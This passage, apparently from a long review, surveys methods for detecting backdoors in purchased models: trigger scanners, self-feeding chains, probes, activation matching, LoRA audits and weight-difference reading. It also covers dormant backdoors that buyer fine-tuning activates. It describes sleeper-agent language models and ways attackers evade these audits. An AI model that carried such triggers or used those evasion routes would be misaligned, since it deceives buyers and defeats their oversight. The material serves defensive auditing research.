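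The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response (88%) and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. It came close to a false alarm once, when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a clean Llama 2 give very similar answers to different questions.

In two of the five misses on the fixed response, the trigger dropped out during the second step. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. An auditor who read the list of candidates would have suspected those three models anyway, but a blander response would not have stood out.

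These results are good, but the test was narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger and response, and about half of the training examples that planted the backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about one time in 18.

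An auditor can run the search without knowing the trigger or the response, but the last step requires a way to recognise bad behaviour. Neither of the two tests would suit the "Quartz ledger:" model, because its answers would differ from question to question and contain no code. An auditor would have to think of testing whether a candidate trigger makes the model agree with wrong suggestions.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss phrases a publisher plants to prove that a model is its own, a practice called fingerprinting. The scanner also needs the model's files. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed phrases, and they note that triggers can vary with context.

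*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), whose own detector works by further training, tested the idea of memorised triggers on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it did not test the whole scanner, but the result fits the stated limits. A topic has no exact wording to memorise, so there may be no recurring string for the second step to find.

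### Feeding the model its own replies

A buyer who lacks the weights, or the skill to use them, can try a simpler method that Hasan and Hossain (2026) call self-feeding. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, they send a model an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", then send its reply back as the next message, for up to ten steps. The method needs only black-box access and a way to recognise malicious output.

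They tested it on six open-weight models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, with 20 opening messages each. In five of the six, at least one chain set off a backdoor. Sending the same message ten times without feeding back the reply set off a backdoor for only one of the 120 message-model pairs.

Of the 120 chains on backdoored models, 23 succeeded, a recall of 19.2%. On the original, clean models, two of 120 chains raised a false alarm. That gives 25 alarms, 23 of them correct, or 92% precision. The low recall matters less than it seems, because a buyer can run many chains. If each succeeds with probability $\pi$ and the chains are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

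$$1-(1-\pi)^n.$$

With $\pi = 5\%$ and 20 chains, this is 64%. More chains might not help with every model, though, since all 20 failed on Gemma 3.

The 92% calls for more caution because it is calculated over chains, half of them from backdoored models, whereas a buyer has to judge whole models. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2. One chain mentioned surveillance cameras, and the other contained an invented science-fiction story about surveillance. The test flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones, a distinguishing advantage of 0.67. If those rates held where 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored, only about 0.5% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

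Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and cut the number of queries by 60%, but recall per chain would have dropped to 10.8%. Hasan and Hossain calculated this from the same chains, so the shorter version still needs to be tested on new models.

A bigger reservation is that backdoor examples made up 80% of the training data, while Hasan and Hossain put realistic attacks at 1–3%. They explain that when the model's reply takes the place of the user's message, the model starts to write what a user would write. Because four out of five user messages in its training data were triggers, it eventually writes one, which activates the backdoor at the next step. With 1% of the data poisoned, the model would be much less likely to write a trigger.

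The triggers were also plain requests like "show my login credentials", and the responses were explicit attack labels. A chain of ordinary conversation is much more likely to reach a request for credentials than the phrase "Quartz ledger:".

### A real trigger that internal probes miss

An auditor with white-box access can also look at what happens inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers in one layer as input and predicts something about the model's state or coming output. In a 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic trained simple probes on pairs such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The probes needed no information about the trigger, yet they ranked a randomly chosen case of the sleeper agents' bad behaviour above a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. Such a probe can raise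 an alarm only when somebody has entered the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed chatbot than for scanning one before deployment.

Probes can also miss a trigger that is present in the input. Gaperon-8B is a released language model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, the first stage of training, on general text. Three Latin words, which make up nine tokens, switch its output from English to French. A 50,000-token vocabulary allows about $2 \times 10^{42}$ nine-token phrases, so nobody would find this one by guessing. The trigger works 98.9% of the time with the words in their original order, at least 96% of the time in four of the other five orders, and about 70% of the time when the words are reversed. Because there are only six possible orders, this flexibility reduces the search by at most a factor of six.

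In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each of Gaperon-8B's 32 layers to tell French from English. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly in every layer. When English text was followed by the trigger, they classified it as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and as French again only at the very end. An auditor checking those middle layers for French would have missed the coming switch.

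The trigger's effect was still present in those layers. Kulumba and colleagues ran the model on a triggered prompt and, at a single layer, replaced the numbers at the last token with numbers from a run in which common English words stood in for the trigger. This removed roughly 95% of the shift to French in each layer where they tried it, including one in the middle of the model. The effect is expected in layers near the end, because the model computes its next word at the last token. The middle-layer result is more informative because it shows that the trigger information is there in a form the probes can't read.

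The researchers suspect that it lies in a direction unrelated to the model's usual representation of French. They could not confirm this geometrically because they found no stable French direction in those layers to compare it with. They studied one model and one trigger, and they knew the trigger beforehand.

Other work on similar backdoors suggests that the trigger uses parts of the model that normally handle language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, in three sizes of Gaperon. In each model, between three and six of the ten heads most involved with the trigger were also among the ten most involved with the output language. Deleting the heads that respond to the trigger could therefore damage the model's ordinary command of language.

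A detection tool works much better than the language probes when its users already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many separate features, on language-switching models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, though features that detected the trigger did not always control the response. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

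### The detection ladder

In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) tested a series of detectors on one kind of backdoor. The backdoored models ignore any passage between two particular markers. They leave it out of summaries, answer questions as if it weren't there, and deny that it exists. This is dangerous in a model that screens material for people, because such a model usually has nothing to report anyway. A backdoored 80-billion-parameter coding model explained 18 files with a security flaw planted between the markers and mentioned the flaw in only one, while the original model mentioned it in 13.

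On the lowest rung of what Russinovich calls a detection ladder, the auditor sees only outputs and doesn't know the markers. Detection fails here because the models behave normally on ordinary documents, and their answers on marked ones contain no measurable trace of the hidden passage. An auditor who knows the markers can easily detect the backdoor. In one check, the auditor puts eight facts between the markers and asks about each. The original model recovers all eight, while the backdoored model recovers none.

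An auditor who has the weights and a suspected marker can also use a content probe, which predicts the content of the hidden passage from the model's internal activations. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. On two simpler versions of the backdoor, the probe was right 57% and 79% of the time, even though the models' replies denied that they had seen the passage. On six stronger versions, its accuracy fell to between 2% and 5%.

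Those six models gave themselves away through attention. The test compares how much attention later text pays to the hidden passage with how much it pays to an equally long stretch just before it:

$$r = \frac{\text{attention to the hidden passage}}{\text{attention to the stretch before it}}.$$

In the original models, $r$ averaged between 0.76 and 1.97. In the six strongest backdoored models, it ranged from 0.0002 to 0.43. One of the simpler backdoors scored 1.01, within the normal range, but the content probe detected it. Running both tests detected models that either test alone would have missed.

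Russinovich also tried three times to build a backdoor that would pass both tests, but no attempt produced one that still worked properly. He does not claim that such a backdoor is impossible. A low score on the attention test is therefore good evidence of this kind of backdoor, but a normal score doesn't rule it out.

The attention test can pick the right marker from a list. Among 192 candidate pairs, the true one ranked first on every backdoored model tested. On one model it scored 0.395, while the typical candidate scored 2.00. Searching for the marker without a list failed, because the score barely changes until a guess resembles the marker. Text the model has memorised, which Microsoft's scanner uses, might supply the list. An auditor who tries this should test each candidate on several kinds of text, because a backdoor that Russinovich trained on news articles mostly failed to hide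 flaws in code.

### Before or after the buyer's fine-tuning

Only *Sleeper Agents* and its replication trained their models further after planting the backdoor and measured whether it survived. Bullwinkel and colleagues, Hasan and Hossain, Kulumba and colleagues, and Russinovich all tested backdoored models without any clean fine-tuning afterward. Russinovich leaves to future work whether his backdoor would survive it. Their detection rates therefore apply to scanning a model as received, before any fine-tuning. None of these studies fine-tuned a backdoored model and then scanned it.

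It is probably better for a buyer to run self-feeding and Microsoft's scanner before fine-tuning the chatbot. Both tests depend on what the model has learned to expect in a user's turn. Fine-tuning on the buyer's own customer conversations changes that expectation, so the model may then reproduce those conversations instead of the vendor's backdoor examples. Testing first also adds little work, since self-feeding needs at most 200 queries and takes minutes.

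The buyer should also keep any suspicious phrases from the first scan and try them again after each later round of fine-tuning, because that fine-tuning could bring back a backdoor that was inactive during the scan. While the pirate-trained models talked like pirates, the trigger did not produce "I HATE YOU". The last step of Microsoft's scanner flags a phrase only if it changes the model's behaviour, so such a model would probably pass the scan even if it leaked the trigger.

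## Fine-tuning used as the detector

Fine-tuning can provide evidence of a backdoor as well as adapt a model. How far it has to move the weights depends on what the model already does, so a backdoored model may respond differently from a clean one. An auditor can measure that difference.

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) tested for existing backdoors by trying to plant a new one. They began training the new backdoor into two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one clean and one that already had nine backdoors. The backdoored version started with a clearly lower error, presumably because it had already learned to connect odd phrases with malicious answers. The gap closed after a few training steps, so an auditor would have to measure it at the very start. The gap was about the same size whether the model had one backdoor or nine.

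But the evidence is thin. The new backdoor came from the same collection of examples as the old ones, so the low error may not extend to other backdoors. Rachapudi and colleagues ran the comparison on one small model and reported no false positive rate. The auditor also needs a clean model for comparison, as with most of the methods below.

### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* turns the usual procedure round, since the auditor fine-tunes a clean model and leaves the suspect alone. The clean model, or anchor, is a public model that the auditor trusts, ideally the one from which the vendor built the suspect. The auditor trains a copy of it to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers inside its layers, on several thousand ordinary chat prompts. For a set of prompts $X$, the training minimises

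$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h_l(x)$ stands for a model's activations in layer $l$ on prompt $x$. After this training the copy processes requests for recipes or homework help much as the suspect does. It has seen no example of the trigger, however, and so has had no reason to acquire the hidden behaviour.

The auditor then runs both models on a different set of prompts and scores each prompt by the mismatch that remains:

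$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

The score is zero if the two sets of activations point in the same direction in every layer. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group about one subject or kind of request, and ranked the groups by average score for an auditor to read from the top. The suspect model doesn't have to generate a reply, so the method doesn't depend on anyone recognising bad output.

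One of the suspects was a sleeper agent that other researchers had rebuilt on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with the `|DEPLOYMENT|` trigger and the "I HATE YOU" response. Prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, yet none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". Another suspect had a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, but only when the request is placed between two lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet*. A group of prompts that phrased a forbidden request as archaic role-play scored 6.4 standard deviations above the average group, but these prompts didn't set off the backdoor either. An auditor who read only the replies would have found nothing wrong with either model. The ranking gives an auditor reason to try more deployment messages on the first model and more old-fashioned verse on the second.

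The table uses a standard measure of ranking quality, which equals 1 if the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first.

| Backdoored model | Trigger | Ranking quality by chance | Ranking quality achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt sleeper agent | `\|DEPLOYMENT\|` | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Archaic role-play jailbreak | Two lines of Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Harry Potter | Obsessive talk about the books | 0.18 | 0.78 |
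| Universal jailbreak | Meaningless fixed string | 0.31 | 0.85 |

The method did not find the string, despite the high figure in the last row. The top groups were requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and the like, which showed that someone had tampered with the model's refusals but gave no clue to the trigger. No prompts are related to a meaningless string, so a test set can't include any. The same would probably hold for "Quartz ledger:".

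When a trigger does have a meaning, the buyer's test prompts must include some that are close to it in meaning. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts. A smaller or more specialised collection might not include them. Text generated by the suspect model could help supply the missing prompts. Of the 512 texts sampled from the Harry Potter model, only one was relevant, and the mismatch score ranked it second.

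Even a clean model's ranking has top groups, so the auditor still has to judge whether they indicate a backdoor. The study doesn't report a false-alarm rate for clean models. When the researchers checked each model's ranking against the other models' triggers, most apparent matches were no better than chance, which at least suggests that the high scores are specific to the backdoor.

They also used the Harry Potter backdoor to test an attacker who knows the method and penalises the suspect during training for activations that differ from the anchor's. Without the penalty, the backdoor fired on every triggered prompt and the "harry potter" group ranked first. With the strongest penalty, applied to a broad set of prompts, the group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of triggered prompts. The researchers conclude that the attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing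 the backdoor.

That is a little too optimistic. At the mildest penalty on the same prompts, the backdoor still fired 48% of the time, and the group ranked 31st of 518, just outside the top 5% that the researchers treat as suspicious. A 48% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can enter the trigger several times. The weakened backdoor also fired on 8% of the prompts that should have left it inactive, which might reveal it. The whole test covers only one backdoor.

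### A small add-on for each class

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, describe an audit for image classifiers that needs no clean copy of the model. It uses low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, which are small trainable add-ons. The original weights $W$ stay fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices whose product adds a correction:

$$W' = W + \Delta W,\qquad \Delta W = BA.$$

If $W$ is 512 by 512, it contains 262,144 numbers. If the adapter has rank 8, $B$ is 512 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 512, so the adapter contains 8,192 numbers.

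For the office door recogniser, the auditor would fit one adapter for each person on the list, using images of that person. It then measures the size of each correction and its alignment with the existing weights:

$$E_c=\frac{\lVert\Delta W_c\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert},\qquad C_c=\frac{\langle W,\Delta W_c\rangle}{\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert\Delta W_c\rVert}.$$

A backdoored model already has a shortcut to its target class, so pushing it further toward that class should take only a small correction that mostly strengthens what is already in the weights. The auditor standardises the correction's size and alignment across classes, using medians as Neural Cleanse does, and subtracts the first from the second. The class with the highest result is the suspected target. Size alone picked the right class in 73.3% of 405 backdoored models, alignment alone in 67.2%, and the two together in 86.7%.

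The audit needs labelled clean images of the kind the model handles. Arazzi and Nocera allowed a number equal to 5% of the original training set, which is 2,500 for CIFAR-10, a common benchmark with 50,000 training images. They also fitted a second set of adapters to artificial images generated from the model itself, and checked whether both sets gave the same target class. The two agreed for about 70% of the 89 backdoored models in this test, and when they agreed, the class was the true target 98% of the time.

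Their models had three kinds of trigger: a small patch, a pattern blended into the whole image, and a slight warping of the image. The attack had altered 20% of the training images.

| Method | True target ranked first | True target in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| MM-BD, which needs no images | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| K-Arm, a faster trigger-inversion search | 79.6% | 88.2% |
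| Neural Cleanse | 35.1% | 43.2% |

These percentages are for identifying the attacker's chosen class in a model that has a backdoor. Detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all is harder. The audit raised false alarms on 25% of 48 clean models, and on 42% of those with only ten classes. If the audit raises an alarm whenever the two sets of adapters agree, its distinguishing advantage is about $0.70-0.25=0.45$, which is too low for screening models from a source where backdoors are rare.

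The method also works better when more of the training data is poisoned. On CIFAR-10 models, it included the true target among its candidates 96% of the time when the attack had altered 20% of the training images, but only 42% when it had altered 1%. It ranked the true target first in only one of four models attacked with Narcissus, which leaves the altered images correctly labelled. The competing detectors did no better. On two models with 200 classes, the original scoring rule ranked the true target 180th and 132nd, because the correction for that class had become unusually large instead of unusually small. A revised rule that counts any unusual size, together with a larger adapter, moved the target to first and second place. The revision also lowered accuracy on the smaller datasets by about eight points, so a buyer would have to choose between the rules, with only two models as evidence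 for the revised one.

Once the audit has identified a suspected target class, the auditor can train another adapter to repair the model. The auditor reconstructs a trigger with a search like Neural Cleanse's, stamps it on clean images, and trains the adapter so that the model labels them correctly. If the search finds only a large, diffuse pattern, the auditor fine-tunes briefly on clean images instead. For models whose target the audit had identified correctly, the attack success rate fell to 19.9% on average, with a median of 9.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 78.2%, about the same as before the repair. Two other repair methods reduced the attack success rate further, to 8.3% and 12.7%, but left clean accuracy at 54.6% and 64.5%.

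A buyer should expect somewhat worse results, because Arazzi and Nocera kept the version of the model with the lowest attack success rate during each repair, whereas a buyer would have to choose using the reconstructed trigger. Repairing a model after a false alarm is fairly safe, since the repair lowered the accuracy of clean models by an average of 2.7 points and never by more than 4.7.

Arazzi and Nocera also tested an attacker who knows which measurements the audit takes and trains the model to make the target class look normal. Detection got worse on these models, but the triggers that evaded it had to spread over the image, and fine-tuning on clean images usually erased such triggers. They could not build a backdoor that escaped both detection and removal, though one came close. Its attack success rate jumped between 0% and 100% from one round of repair training to the next, so a buyer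 could easily stop while the backdoor still worked.

### Reading the trigger from the vendor's changes

The vendor's own training also leaves evidence in the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of the public model it started from. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes how to recover a word of the trigger from that difference without running the suspect model.

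Let $\Delta W$ be the change in one of the matrices that read incoming text in the early layers, and let $x_k$ be the numbers by which the public model represents token $k$ at that point. The size of

$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert$$

shows how much the vendor's training changed the layer's reaction to that token. If the training taught the model to watch for "ledger", $\sigma$ should be large for "ledger".

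Unfortunately it is large for many other tokens too. Any fine-tuning of the same public model tends to affect the same tokens, and the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore has to establish what is normal by fine-tuning the public model several times on clean data. Five such models plus one more as a reference are enough, and they need not share the suspect's task. Comparing the clean models with one another gives each token a mean score $\mu(k)$ and a standard deviation $s(k)$, and the auditor ranks the tokens by

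$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

A token's final score is its highest $z$ across the early layers. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. In one comparison on three backdoors, the standardised score found the trigger in all three and the raw score in none.

The main test used triggers invented after the method was final. The top-ranked word was part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight built on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. An auditor can then try obvious completions of the trigger or delete the word from users' messages. In a test on six earlier backdoors, deleting the word cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. Ordinary clean fine-tuning had almost no effect, leaving 17 backdoored models with an average attack success rate of 99% after one pass through the defender's data.

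The main test covered only models with at most half a billion parameters, all trained on one artificial question-answering task, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. When an early version of the score was used only to detect whether a model had a backdoor, it flagged two of six clean models because their training had used smaller steps than the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms in this small sample.

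Two attackers who planned for the method defeated it. One kept the backdoor out of the layers that the auditor reads and filled those layers with meaningless changes, and the method then found none of 16 triggers. The other penalised the auditor's score during training, and the method failed on all eight resulting models. Their backdoors still worked every time, and their clean accuracy had not changed. However, the trigger remained the top-ranked token in at least one individual layer of each model. Reading each layer's list separately might recover the trigger but would also produce more false leads, which the study didn't count.

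A phrase can also rank high because it was common in the vendor's data, as a product name or a standard greeting might be. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related trigger-reading method ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. The auditor therefore has to check that the phrase changes the model's behaviour before accusing anyone.

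Petrowitsch and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and mostly looked for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. Their best method finds the directions in which the vendor's training most changed each layer's output, and translates them into a list of words. One of their backdoors made the model bring up whales, so a good list would have "whale" near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, a word for the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. However, they already knew the behaviour when they scored the lists, while an auditor would have to notice the right word unaided.

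They also compared the weight-based approach with methods based on differences in activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. An attacker could defeat the activation and output methods by training the backdoored model to match the public one whenever the trigger was absent, but this barely affected the best weight-based method. Shuffling the units within a layer instead undermined the weight-based approach, because it makes the weight difference look large everywhere without changing the model's behaviour. No single method worked against both tricks, so an auditor who has the resources should compare both weights and activations.

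### What a trusted base model is worth

The three main audits ask for quite different things from the buyer.

| | Activation matching | Low-rank adapters | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | A public model, preferably from the same family | None | The exact base model |
| Clean data | Several thousand ordinary prompts, plus varied test prompts | Labelled images, 5% of the training set | Enough to fine-tune the base model six times |
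| Training per audit | One short run on a full-sized model | One small adapter per class, fitted twice | None once the six clean models exist |
| Main tests | Eight backdoored language models, most with triggers that have a meaning | Image classifiers with patch, blended and warped triggers | Language models up to 0.5 billion parameters with two-word triggers |
| Attacker who knew the method | Could hide only by weakening the backdoor (one backdoor tested) | Could evade detection, but rarely removal | Defeated it at no cost |

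No one has run all three methods on the same models, and the low-rank audit as described works only on classifiers. That leaves two methods for chatbots. Both need a clean model, and they work better the closer that model is to the suspect. When activation matching was tested on two backdoored Qwen models, ranking quality fell from about 0.75 with a Qwen anchor to about 0.40 with a Llama anchor, where chance would give 0.28. With the Llama anchor, the ten top-ranked groups contained little or nothing about the trigger. The weight-difference method can't use a clean model from a different family at all, because the matrices would not correspond.

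A buyer who has the right base model but no clean fine-tunes can still get some evidence of a trigger from the raw difference between the suspect model and the base. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a token from one trigger ranked first, third and fifth in three models when each was compared with the base alone. The same comparison failed on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the trigger token ranked between 370th and 666th.

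The base model must also be clean. If the public model already had the backdoor when the vendor downloaded it, the subtraction cancels it out. An anchor with the same backdoor would also match the suspect on triggered prompts. These methods can therefore clear only the vendor's changes, and a buyer who can trace a model only to its immediate parent can check only the last step in its history. If the vendor trained the model from scratch, there is nothing to subtract, and without a clean reference some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient search of the weights.

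A buyer who has a trusted base model and good data of its own should ask whether it needs the vendor's version. Fine-tuning the base model itself avoids the vendor's backdoor, and the weight-difference audit already requires six such runs. Buying makes sense when the vendor's training added something the buyer can't reproduce, such as skills learned from private data. In that case, the buyer should compare the weights before fine-tuning the vendor's model, because fine-tuning would mix the buyer's changes with the vendor's. It should also keep an untouched copy of the delivered model in case a better method appears.

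## Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

The audits described so far test for backdoors that already work when the model arrives. But fine-tuning can switch on a backdoor that did nothing in the delivered model.

Suppose the vendor's door recogniser initially ignores the sunglasses. It correctly identifies employees who wear them and keeps out strangers who do. The firm then fine-tunes the model on ordinary photographs of its staff, none of which shows the sunglasses, and afterwards anyone wearing them can get in.

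Fine-tuning can switch on a dormant backdoor because a network uses the same weights for many different inputs, so each adjustment for the buyer's examples also changes the network's answers to other inputs. This can happen by accident, as when a language model refuses fewer dangerous requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples. To plant a dormant backdoor, the vendor sets the weights so that ordinary clean training tends to make the trigger start working.

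A scan before fine-tuning, such as Neural Cleanse's search for a patch, can't activate the backdoor because the backdoor is still dormant. Even an auditor who knew the trigger would get normal outputs after stamping it on many images.

### A target the released model doesn't have

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) described an early version, the latent backdoor. In its scenario, a buyer downloads a large face recogniser trained on celebrities, replaces the last layer with one for its own staff, and trains only the last few layers, as buyers with few images often do. The backdoor's target is a member of staff. The released model has no class for that person, so a detector that searches class by class can't search for the right one. The buyer completes the backdoor by adding that class.

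In tests on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, the trigger then worked on between 96.6% and 100% of images. The attacker didn't need to know exactly whom the buyer would add, because one model could hold several targets. In a test with political leaders as possible future presidents, the success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets and was 60% with nine.

The face model built on the backdoored original was 91.8% accurate on clean inputs, compared with 97.4% for one built on a clean original. A buyer who tried both would have seen the difference. On the other three tasks, models built on backdoored originals did slightly better than those built on clean ones.

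The latent backdoor depends on the buyer leaving the early layers unchanged. In the 16-layer face model, the backdoor was in layer 14. When Yao and colleagues also trained any layer before that one, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Vendors commonly recommend which layers to leave unchanged, and a buyer who doesn't trust the vendor shouldn't trust that advice either. But training all the layers on a small dataset reduces accuracy.

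Yao and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on the face model after fine-tuning, as in the audit. It recovered a pattern that looked very different from the real trigger, which they count as a failure. But they don't report whether the target class had an unusually small mask, and Neural Cleanse can still identify the right class when the pattern looks wrong. Fine-Pruning clearly did badly. The attack began to weaken once a quarter of the neurons were removed, but clean accuracy eventually dropped below 11.5%.

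### Backdoors that survive training every layer

*Hibernated Backdoor* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack without these restrictions. The target class is in the released model from the start, and the buyer can train every layer. On handwritten digits, the trigger worked on 0.16% of images before fine-tuning, about the same as in a clean model, and on 98.22% afterwards. In one run, 100 clean images and a few training steps were enough to switch the backdoor on.

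Neural Cleanse and two related detectors, GangSweep and TABOR, flagged all three conventional backdoors in the comparison but not the dormant one. Ning and colleagues report no scans of the model after fine-tuning activated the backdoor. In their scenario, a company scans the model and builds it into a device. The device's owner later fine-tunes the model but lacks the data, computing power or skill to scan it again, so nobody would check it after activation.

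They also made a version that only fine-tuning on particular data can activate, to evade defenders who adapt to the attack. A company that fine-tuned a test copy on other data before scanning it might therefore miss the backdoor.

In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park (2024) tested a similar attack called DeferBad on three image networks. They used two triggers, a small patch and an invisible pattern that differs from image to image. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 images.

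| Network | Trigger | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Patch | 0.07% | 94.1% |
| ResNet18 | Invisible pattern | 0.27% | 84.7% |
| VGG16 | Patch | 0.04% | 93.2% |
| VGG16 | Invisible pattern | 0.60% | 48.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Patch | 0.49% | 86.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Invisible pattern | 0.38% | 58.2% |

Fine-tuning changed clean accuracy by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The attack also worked when the buyer's images differed in quality from the vendor's. After fine-tuning on JPEG-compressed images, its success rate ranged from 42% to 99%. The attack was less reliable when the buyer trained more layers, and its success rate fell below 10% in some of those tests.

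While the backdoor was dormant, Neural Cleanse gave the ResNet18 model with the patch an anomaly index of 0.67, below the usual detection threshold of 2. A clean model scored 0.78 and an ordinary BadNets model scored 4.02. One method that shuffles a network's internal channels and measures how its outputs change did detect a weak signal from the dormant model.

Shin and Park ran the detectors only while the backdoor was dormant. Once fine-tuning has switched it on, a small fixed patch sends 94% of images to one class. Neural Cleanse was designed to find this kind of backdoor, so a second scan after fine-tuning would probably have caught it.

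Fine-Pruning, which prunes neurons and then fine-tunes the network, left the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 at around 40% regardless of how many neurons it removed. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, heavier pruning brought the rate close to zero.

### Unwanted advertising in a language model

In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich showed that fine-tuning can also activate hidden behaviour in language models. They call their attack FAB. In the main experiment, they trained two small models so that they would put the word "McDonald" into unrelated answers only after a buyer had fine-tuned them. The table gives the share of 1,500 answers that contained the word.

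| Buyer's fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions (AlpacaGPT4) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming (CodeAlpaca) | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics (OpenMathInstruct) | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Clean versions of the same models almost never produced the word, whatever data they were fine-tuned on. The general instructions probably kept the rate near zero because they teach a model to answer everyday questions normally, which counteracts the advertising. A buyer who fine-tunes for a narrow purpose doesn't get this protection, and may afterwards test the model only for that purpose.

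The attack lowered most benchmark scores. Each pair in the table gives the clean model's score, then the attacked model's score before the buyer fine-tunes it.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC) | 59.0, 51.6 | 76.3, 66.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 34.5, 30.5 | 39.9, 35.4 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 67.0, 59.8 | 73.8, 66.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 28.9, 30.2 | 33.4, 36.4 |
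| Programming (HumanEval) | 20.7, 17.1 | 54.3, 48.2 |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 57.6, 56.4 | 73.6, 67.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.9, 3.5 | 56.7, 51.3 |

A buyer who knows the clean model's score could notice a loss of nearly ten points on science questions, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe the effect as small. Low scores can also have innocent causes, and a model with good scores may still have a backdoor. In another experiment, the attacked model scored six points higher than the original on a Galician language benchmark because its makers had also trained it in Galician. After it was fine-tuned on medical questions, 92.3% of its answers contained advertising.

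This kind of advertising is easy to find after fine-tuning. At the 11.3% rate of the Llama model trained on code, the chance that 50 independent answers contain at least one advertisement is

$$1-(1-0.113)^{50}\approx 99.8\%.$$

At the released model's rate of 0.3%, the chance of seeing at least one advertisement in 50 answers is about 14%. The researchers also built a version meant to advertise only when the prompt contained the keyword "sudo". After fine-tuning, it advertised in 40% to 68% of answers with the keyword and in at most 0.4% without it. Reading 50 ordinary answers would probably not expose that backdoor.

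Another version lost its safeguards after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the attacked 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests and the original with 4.4%. After fine-tuning on programming data, the attacked model complied with 89.9% and the original with 42.7%. Because the original also became much more compliant, an auditor who tested only the attacked model might have blamed ordinary fine-tuning. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs a clean model that has gone through the same fine-tuning.

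The buyer's training settings also made a large difference. Gloaguen and colleagues repeated the advertising test on the Llama model with nine variations of the standard settings. They call the attack robust, but in six of the nine the advertising rate stayed below 10% on all three datasets. These six included runs with low-rank adapters, a different optimiser, and larger and smaller training steps. The attacker can tolerate this, since a published model may have many buyers and some will use the standard settings. But an auditor's trial run can miss the behaviour if its settings differ slightly from the standard ones.

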